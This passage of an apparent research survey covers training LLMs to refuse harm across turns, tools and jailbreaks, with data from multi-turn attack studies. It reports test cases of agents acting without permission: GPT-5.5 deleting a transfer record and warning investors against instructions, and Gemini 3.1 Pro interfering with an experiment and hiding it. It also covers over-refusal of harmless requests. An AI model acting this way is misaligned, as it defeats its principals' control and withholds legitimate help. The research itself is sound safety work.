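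They also found that such experiments can mislead. Their chat data contained no tool calls, and some of the trained models became worse at using tools. Such a model may invent an excuse for not making a call, which can look like a principled refusal. Google DeepMind reduced the problem by mixing in ordinary training data. Any study that trains on chat and counts harmful actions by agents needs to show that the agents can still do harmless work.

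Safety training on agentic tasks doesn't guarantee generalisation either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that imitate a safe teacher with models that imitate one that ignores safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on tasks from training, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The proposed reason is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. If so, some failures that look like effects of dialogue state may come from the difficulty of working out what is safe in an unfamiliar task.

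Agentic safety training may at least be durable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the safety gained from such training survived later training for helpfulness. In the shipping experiment, by contrast, 2% of the examples undid most of what the documents had taught. This may be because those examples directly contradicted the charter, while training an agent to be helpful need not contradict its safety training.

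### Refusing a user and respecting a user's authority

Good results on agentic misalignment do not show that a model will refuse harmful requests. The two behaviours can even conflict, as in a fictional fraud scenario from Lynch and colleagues. GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. In one run, it sent investors a payment figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then removed the record of a $35,000 transfer to the founder. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a second run, it refused to send the figure at all. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and later warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop.

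The agent failed to refuse in the first run and acted without permission in the third. Training a model to care more about harm might reduce the first problem while making the second more common. In both runs, the agent should have declined openly and left the decision to people with the authority to make it.

Newer models also still act without permission in tests. In another scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Five Claude models from versions 4.5 to 4.8 each interfered in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, but always told the team. These Claude models came after Anthropic had changed its training and reported perfect scores on the blackmail test. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, partly by testing Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so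 the rates don't estimate how often this happens in normal use. Still, the improvement on blackmail did not extend to every unauthorised action.

The laboratories' studies provide little direct evidence about harmful requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and trait training raised the score. But both models were already close to the maximum, which left little room to measure how much the training helped.

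## Which training data would cover the range of dialogue states?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer distinguishes six turn positions, four roles, five task phases, three output channels and four context lengths. Together these make

$$6 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4 = 1{,}440$$

dialogue states. With twenty kinds of harm, there are 28,800 cells, each of which puts one kind of harm in one state. Harmful questions at the start of a chat fill only twenty cells, one for each kind of harm.

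The real range is larger, because this count leaves out the place within the reply and describes the preceding context only by its length. Including three places would triple the count to 86,400 cells. But some cells can't occur. The opening message can't arrive in tool output, which rules out 60 of the 1,440 states, and an agent can't be halfway through a task before it has been given one.

### Covering pairs of values

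Filling every cell would take many examples, so a developer could borrow a method from software testing called pairwise coverage. Testers choose a set of tests in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. Here that takes at least 20 × 6 = 120 examples, because every kind of harm has to appear at every turn position and each example contains only one such pair. The same examples can also cover pairs involving the other components. A request for help with fraud could arrive in a tool result at the tenth turn, halfway through a task and after a long context, and the model could carry it out with a tool call. This example covers 15 pairs. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 examples.

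Pairwise coverage works in software testing when one or two settings are enough to cause a failure. If refusal fails only when fraud, a tool call and a long context occur together, a training set that covers every pair may miss that combination. Training examples also have to improve behaviour in combinations missing from the data, whereas a test only has to expose a failure. Recovery examples, swapped-role examples and chats with unused tool definitions each vary one or two components of the state, and their benefits carry over only partly to other states.

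A table of dialogue states cannot capture failures that depend on the whole course of a conversation. Two conversations can reach the sixth user message with the same topic, role, output channel and length, one through unrelated questions and the other by moving steadily towards a harmful aim. Both fall in the same cell of the table, yet a model may refuse in one and comply in the other. If each of the five earlier messages could be one of four kinds, that cell would contain 4⁵ = 1,024 histories. Listing every history is impractical, so developers have to sample conversations instead.

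### Written conversations that end in a refusal

The most direct approach is to collect multi-turn attacks and replace the harmful reply with a refusal. SafeMTData (2024) does this with conversations from ActorAttack, an automated attack. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, built XGuard-Train, a much larger set. They started with 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories. One model planned two to five conversations for each request, with different personas and settings, and another carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that explained the problem. The set contains 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 exchanges.

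They then fine-tuned two open models on ordinary instruction data, alone or mixed with one of the safety sets. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded.

| Model and attack | Ordinary data only | With SafeMTData | With XGuard-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, ActorAttack | 44.0% | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, X-Teaming | 80.5% | 49.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ActorAttack | 21.4% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
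| Qwen2.5 7B, X-Teaming | 79.2% | 77.4% | 40.9% |

Each set protected best against the attack that produced it. In Qwen, SafeMTData more than halved the success rate of ActorAttack but barely affected that of X-Teaming, although both attacks are multi-turn chats of similar length. The models seem to have learned something about the path a conversation takes as well as its current position, and a grid of states doesn't capture the path. Some protection did carry over to a different attack, though. When an earlier model, Llama-3 8B, was trained on SafeMTData, only 12% of Crescendo attacks succeeded, compared with 60% for the original model.

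X-Teaming attacks succeeded 91.8% of the time against the same SafeMTData-trained Llama-3 model. This comparison favoured the attacker, because Rahman and colleagues had chosen the attack's settings by trying them on a model trained with SafeMTData. X-Teaming also succeeded more often when they allowed more plans, longer conversations and more rewriting. Its success rate rose from 49.1% to 93.7% against Llama-3.1 trained with SafeMTData, and from 22.6% to 52.2% against Llama-3.1 trained with XGuard-Train.

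XGuard-Train contains more conversations than there are states in the illustrative grid, but they are all chats in which a user asks for text. Even if they included every turn position and context length, they would cover only 6 × 4 = 24 of the 1,440 states. More conversations of the same kind would add examples of those 24 states but would not cover any others.

It is unclear whether training on XGuard-Train makes models wrongly refuse more requests. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, Llama's error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% after this training, while Qwen's fell from 34.9% to 27.8%. These error rates combine refusals of harmless prompts with answers to harmful ones, so either could have changed. After the same training, Llama's rate of harmful replies to one set of single-turn jailbreaks rose from 10% to 18%.

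### Conversations that adapt to the model

A fixed conversation can't change in response to what the model has learned, so *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added attacks that another model wrote during training. The paper used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text.

Their method has three stages. They first turned single questions about images into harmless, disguised and openly adversarial conversations of up to ten turns. Next, one model played the user and another the assistant, and the researchers kept a conversation only if every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average. They fine-tuned on 12,934 of these conversations. Finally, in reinforcement learning on 2,000 more, a tutor model scored each reply and wrote the next attack in response to it. The reward for a whole conversation combined its worst turn with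 its average:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r.$$

If nine replies score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward is 0.45. One bad reply therefore lowers the reward much more than it would under a simple average.

The table shows the share of tests that each model passed for safety. TIS, SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM are earlier methods that use single-turn data.

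| Training | 3B, single-turn | 3B, multi-turn | 7B, single-turn | 7B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3% | 12.6% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| TIS | 73.2% | 26.9% | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL | 73.5% | 23.8% | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0% | 32.4% | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| SaFeR-Steer | 81.8% | 55.6% | 87.9% | 64.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models trained on single turns lose over 40% of their safety in conversation. The drop was roughly that many percentage points for TIS and SPA-VL, but only 19 for the larger SaFeR-VLM model. Some of the loss comes from the test itself, because the multi-turn tests used stronger attacks and a different pass mark. SaFeR-Steer's scores fell by 23 to 26 points even though it had trained on conversations.

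A model can fail the test without giving a harmful answer. The judge scored safety from −3 to 3, giving a bare refusal 0 and a refusal with a lecture 2. A single reply needed a 3 to pass, and a conversation needed an average of at least 2.8, so a model that gave only bare refusals would have failed every time. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is easier to interpret. It fell from 82% to 32% in the smaller model and from 68% to 28% in the larger one.

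The best evidence on coverage comes from a comparison that used the same methods to train the 3-billion-parameter model on either single turns or conversations. Fine-tuning raised the model's multi-turn score from 12.6% to 21.8% with single-turn data and to 41.6% with conversations. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the single-turn version's score to 17.1% and raised the multi-turn version's to 55.5%. We would expect these results if refusal depended partly on the dialogue states in the training data. However, a six-turn conversation also contains six replies to learn from, so the multi-turn version may have had more training examples as well as more varied ones.

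The earlier fine-tuning on prepared conversations mattered more than the tutor's adaptive follow-ups. Removing the fine-tuning cut the score from 55.5% to 24.5%, while removing the follow-ups cut it only to 51.1%. Training on conversations also improved single-turn safety, so the transfer ran in both directions. Helpfulness scores rose too, but the judge counted a correct refusal as helpful, so these scores don't measure how many harmless requests the model refused.

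Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, used reinforcement learning to concentrate training on the turns where a model behaves inconsistently. They sampled eight replies at each turn and gave the turn more weight according to

$$U_t = \operatorname{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar r_t},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_t$ is the variance of the safety scores and $\bar r_t$ their average. With 7,000 conversations, this lowered attack success by more than 10% on multi-turn tests. They suggest that the second factor also deals with turns where the model is always unsafe. But if all eight replies are equally unsafe, the variance is zero and so is $U_t$, whatever the average. The method therefore gives the least extra weight to states where the model always fails, which are the ones that a state-bound refusal rule would produce.

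### Marking the turn that completes the harm

Multi-turn data also has to teach a model when to refuse. Someone might ask how shops process refunds, then what their receipts contain, then for an editable copy of a particular shop's receipt. The model has no good reason to refuse the first question, but if it waits until a fourth request to refuse, it may already have provided the editable receipt.

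Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, label the earliest turn at which the model's reply would give the user enough to cause harm. Their dataset contains attacks that branch into different continuations, along with harmless conversations that resemble them. The harmless conversations are essential because a model trained only on attacks could learn to refuse whenever a conversation becomes long or technical. Shen and colleagues used the data to train TurnGate, a separate monitor that checks each candidate reply before the user sees it. They report that TurnGate detected harmful aims substantially better than existing methods while wrongly refusing few requests, and that it also worked on new subjects, attack methods and target models.

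This generalisation suggests that the monitor learned something broader from the labels than the script of one attack. But a monitor has only one task when it reads the whole conversation, whereas the model also has to be a helpful participant. A monitor can therefore succeed without changing what the model has learned. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate moderator on human-labelled conversations, and the moderator's warnings to the main model reduced attack success by 51.2%. This result is limited as evidence about refusal training for the same reason.

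*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses turn labels to train the model itself. It separates the final harmful turn from the earlier turns that make it possible, and pairs each kind with a different rewritten reply. Training on both kinds reduced the success of multi-turn attacks more than training on final turns alone did. It also reduced the success of single-turn attacks, so training on turns from the middle of a conversation helped at the start too.

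### Conversations with tools

Chat data contains no tool calls or tool outputs. ToolSafety, a 2025 dataset, contains 15,569 multi-turn conversations with tools. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes each item as having a system message with tool definitions, a user's instructions, the assistant's tool calls and the results. The situations call for refusal or caution, so the data includes safety decisions during a task as well as at its start.

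Only some of these conversations are suitable for testing tool calls. When *Who Tests the Testers?* adapted the set, 6,234 items, or 40%, had at least one tool call with a valid definition for the tool. The paper grouped those items into video, shopping, search and general utilities, so they covered some kinds of action better than others.

The choice of actions matters because looking something up and changing something can cause different kinds of harm. *AgentAlign* (2025) points out that an earlier dataset, ToolAlign, consisted mainly of requests for information and overlooked actions such as sending email or downloading software. A model could learn from such data to refuse harmful searches but still send a harmful message. The illustrative grid would count both as tool calls, so its three output channels don't show this additional gap in coverage.

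*ToolSafe* (2026) labels the tool call at each step of an agent's work as safe, potentially unsafe or clearly unsafe. It separately records whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call was linked to a prompt injection. These separate labels are useful for training because a single "unsafe" label would teach the same response to harmful requests and injected instructions.

Tool-use data also needs harmless tasks in the same states. Otherwise refusal training can stop a model from using tools at all, as it did with two models in Nawal and colleagues' experiment. The side effect to measure is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent abandons, including those it has already begun.

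### The same behaviour in two contexts

Consistency training teaches a model to behave in one context as it does in another. For each model they studied, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected 830 to 1,330 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. They then trained the model to answer the jailbreak version with the refusal it had given to the plain request. A second variant trained the model to match its internal activations between the two prompts on the text they shared.

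The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two test sets in each column.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless but alarming requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8%, 47.2% | 89.5%, 98.1% |
| Same reply | 2.9%, 8.4% | 77.9%, 73.1% |
| Same activations | 52.2%, 24.0% | 81.4%, 95.2% |
| Replies from an older model | 11.2%, 13.9% | 82.6%, 87.5% |

Training the model to match the reply nearly eliminated successful attacks on one test but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests on the other. The harmless sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so the exact increase in refusals is uncertain, and it also varied by model. In Gemma 3 27B, the same training cut attack success from 76.4% to 11.0% on the first set. It left the rate of harmless requests answered unchanged on one test and lowered it from 97.1% to 89.4% on the other. Irpan and colleagues did not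 mix in harmless examples, which would probably have reduced these refusals.

Replies from an older model worked almost as well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from practising refusal in the jailbreak context, regardless of which model wrote the refusal. Matching replies also made the internal activations for the two prompts less alike in Gemma 3 4B, the only model the researchers checked, which they had trained not to echo users' mistaken opinions. A model can therefore learn to behave consistently without processing the two prompts in the same way.

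These experiments changed the wording around a request, not the dialogue state, but the method could be adapted. If $s_0$ is the first turn of a chat, the training loss for a harmful request $c$ would be

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{s \ne s_0} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c, s), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, s_0),$$

where $y$ is the original model's own refusal in the first turn. The data would then be fairly cheap, since one good refusal could supply the target at turn ten, after a tool result and in the middle of a task.

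However, the method needs a plain version of the request that the model already refuses, and a gradual attack may not contain one. It also suits refusals better than harmless requests, because a helpful first-turn answer is often the wrong response when an agent should be making a tool call. With injected instructions, the model *should* behave differently when the role changes. The method can also spread bad behaviour. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites research in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

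### Does the objective matter more than coverage?

All these methods except activation matching put training examples in new contexts. But Kutasov and colleagues had already found that adding reasons to replies could matter more than matching the test's dialogue state. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that, for harmful requests, single-turn examples are enough if the training objective makes better use of them. They trained five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 400 single-turn examples, each with a safe and an unsafe reply, and tested them on seven multi-turn attacks.

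Their method, TRACE, gives each token of the safe reply its own weight. It compares the original model with a copy from which other developers removed the refusal direction. The difference $r_j$ between their log-probabilities for token $j$ shows how strongly that token is linked to refusal. TRACE then adds a discounted share of the tokens that follow:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}.$$

Suppose that a reply consists of "I" with $r = 0.6$ and "cannot" with $r = 1.0$. Judged separately, "cannot" gets more weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I" scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1 and outranks "cannot", which stays at 1.0, because "I" leads into the refusal. On the unsafe reply, TRACE lowers the probability of a few selected tokens and likely alternatives to them. It also penalises large changes to the model instead of adding extra harmless examples.

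The table compares versions of Llama-3.1 8B trained on the same 400 examples. DPO is a standard method for training on preferences, and W-DOOR weights each token separately.

| Training | Average success of seven multi-turn attacks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 10.2% |
| W-DOOR | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| TRACE, weakest penalty | 31.3% | 12.2% |
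| TRACE, standard setting | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| TRACE, strongest penalty | 23.6% | 47.5% |

The first version of TRACE is the most informative because it refused about as many safe prompts as W-DOOR, but attacks succeeded about half as often, so a general tendency to refuse is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Adding TRACE's token weights to DPO lowered attack success from 58.9% to 41.3% with the same data and almost the same training time, so the objective clearly matters in these experiments. First-turn examples also protected later turns, which wouldn't happen if safety training worked only in the dialogue states it covered.

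X-Teaming still succeeded 54% of the time on average across the five trained models, and 77% against Qwen-3.5 9B. Testing with single-turn safe prompts may also understate how often models refuse harmless requests in conversation. In one published example, a target model listed common criticisms of political leaders, then refused to say which ones people direct at the current president, calling such criticism illegal or harmful.

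Some of the figures also need checking. The results for the untrained Qwen-3.5 27B match those for the untrained Llama-3.1 8B to two decimal places on all seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. Several results for the comparison methods also recur across models. TRACE did noticeably worse with slightly different settings, so if Li and colleagues chose the settings by their results on these same attacks, the Llama figures somewhat overstate its performance.

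Their theory doesn't do away with coverage either. It limits $R$, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation, to

$$R \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L.$$

$B$ measures how much unsafe text the original model would tend to produce in the contexts the trained model encounters. The covered share $\rho$ is the share of $B$ in contexts with a matching training example. $\Delta$ is how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens in those examples, and $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between an example and its matching context. $L$ is any unsafe tendency that training adds elsewhere.

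With invented values of $\Delta = 3$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $L = 0$, the limit is 31% of $B$ if $\rho = 0.8$ and 83% if $\rho = 0.2$. If $\rho$ stays at 0.8 but $\varepsilon$ rises to 1.5, the limit is 100%, so the theory no longer guarantees any improvement. A training example can match any context with the same harmful aim, at any turn, so first-turn data can cover later turns, but only if $\varepsilon$ is small, meaning that suppression survives the change of state. Advocates of broader coverage doubt that it does. Li and colleagues did not measure $\rho$ or $\varepsilon$.

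### A comparison with equal data

The experiments with TRACE can't settle the dispute because every method in them used the same single-turn data. The XGuard-Train experiments can't settle it either, since they varied the data but not the objective. Comparing results between the two studies wouldn't work because the starting models, attack budgets and judges all differed.

A direct test would train four versions of one model, combining two objectives with two datasets.

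| | First-turn data | Data spread across states |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | A | B |
| TRACE | C | D |

Both datasets could use the same 480 harmful requests, 24 for each of twenty kinds of harm. One would put every request in the first turn. The other would spread them with a pairwise design, so that each kind of harm appeared four times at each of the six turn positions. Both datasets should have the same number of reply tokens used for training, because otherwise longer conversations would again provide more practice. They also need the same number of harmless requests, placed in the same states as the harmful ones. If all late requests were harmful, the model could learn to refuse them regardless of content.

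The key comparison is between B and C. B should refuse more reliably than C in later turns and tool calls if coverage matters more than the objective, and less reliably if the objective matters more. D would show whether the two improvements add up or one makes the other unnecessary. Tool calls would be an especially hard test for TRACE, because all seven of its multi-turn attacks took place in chat.

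The tests should include combinations of states missing from both datasets, as well as gradual attacks not used to build the data. Every version should face the same number of attempts, and the researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds. They should also compare the versions at the same rate of refusing harmless requests, measured in every state, so that no version scores better just by refusing more.
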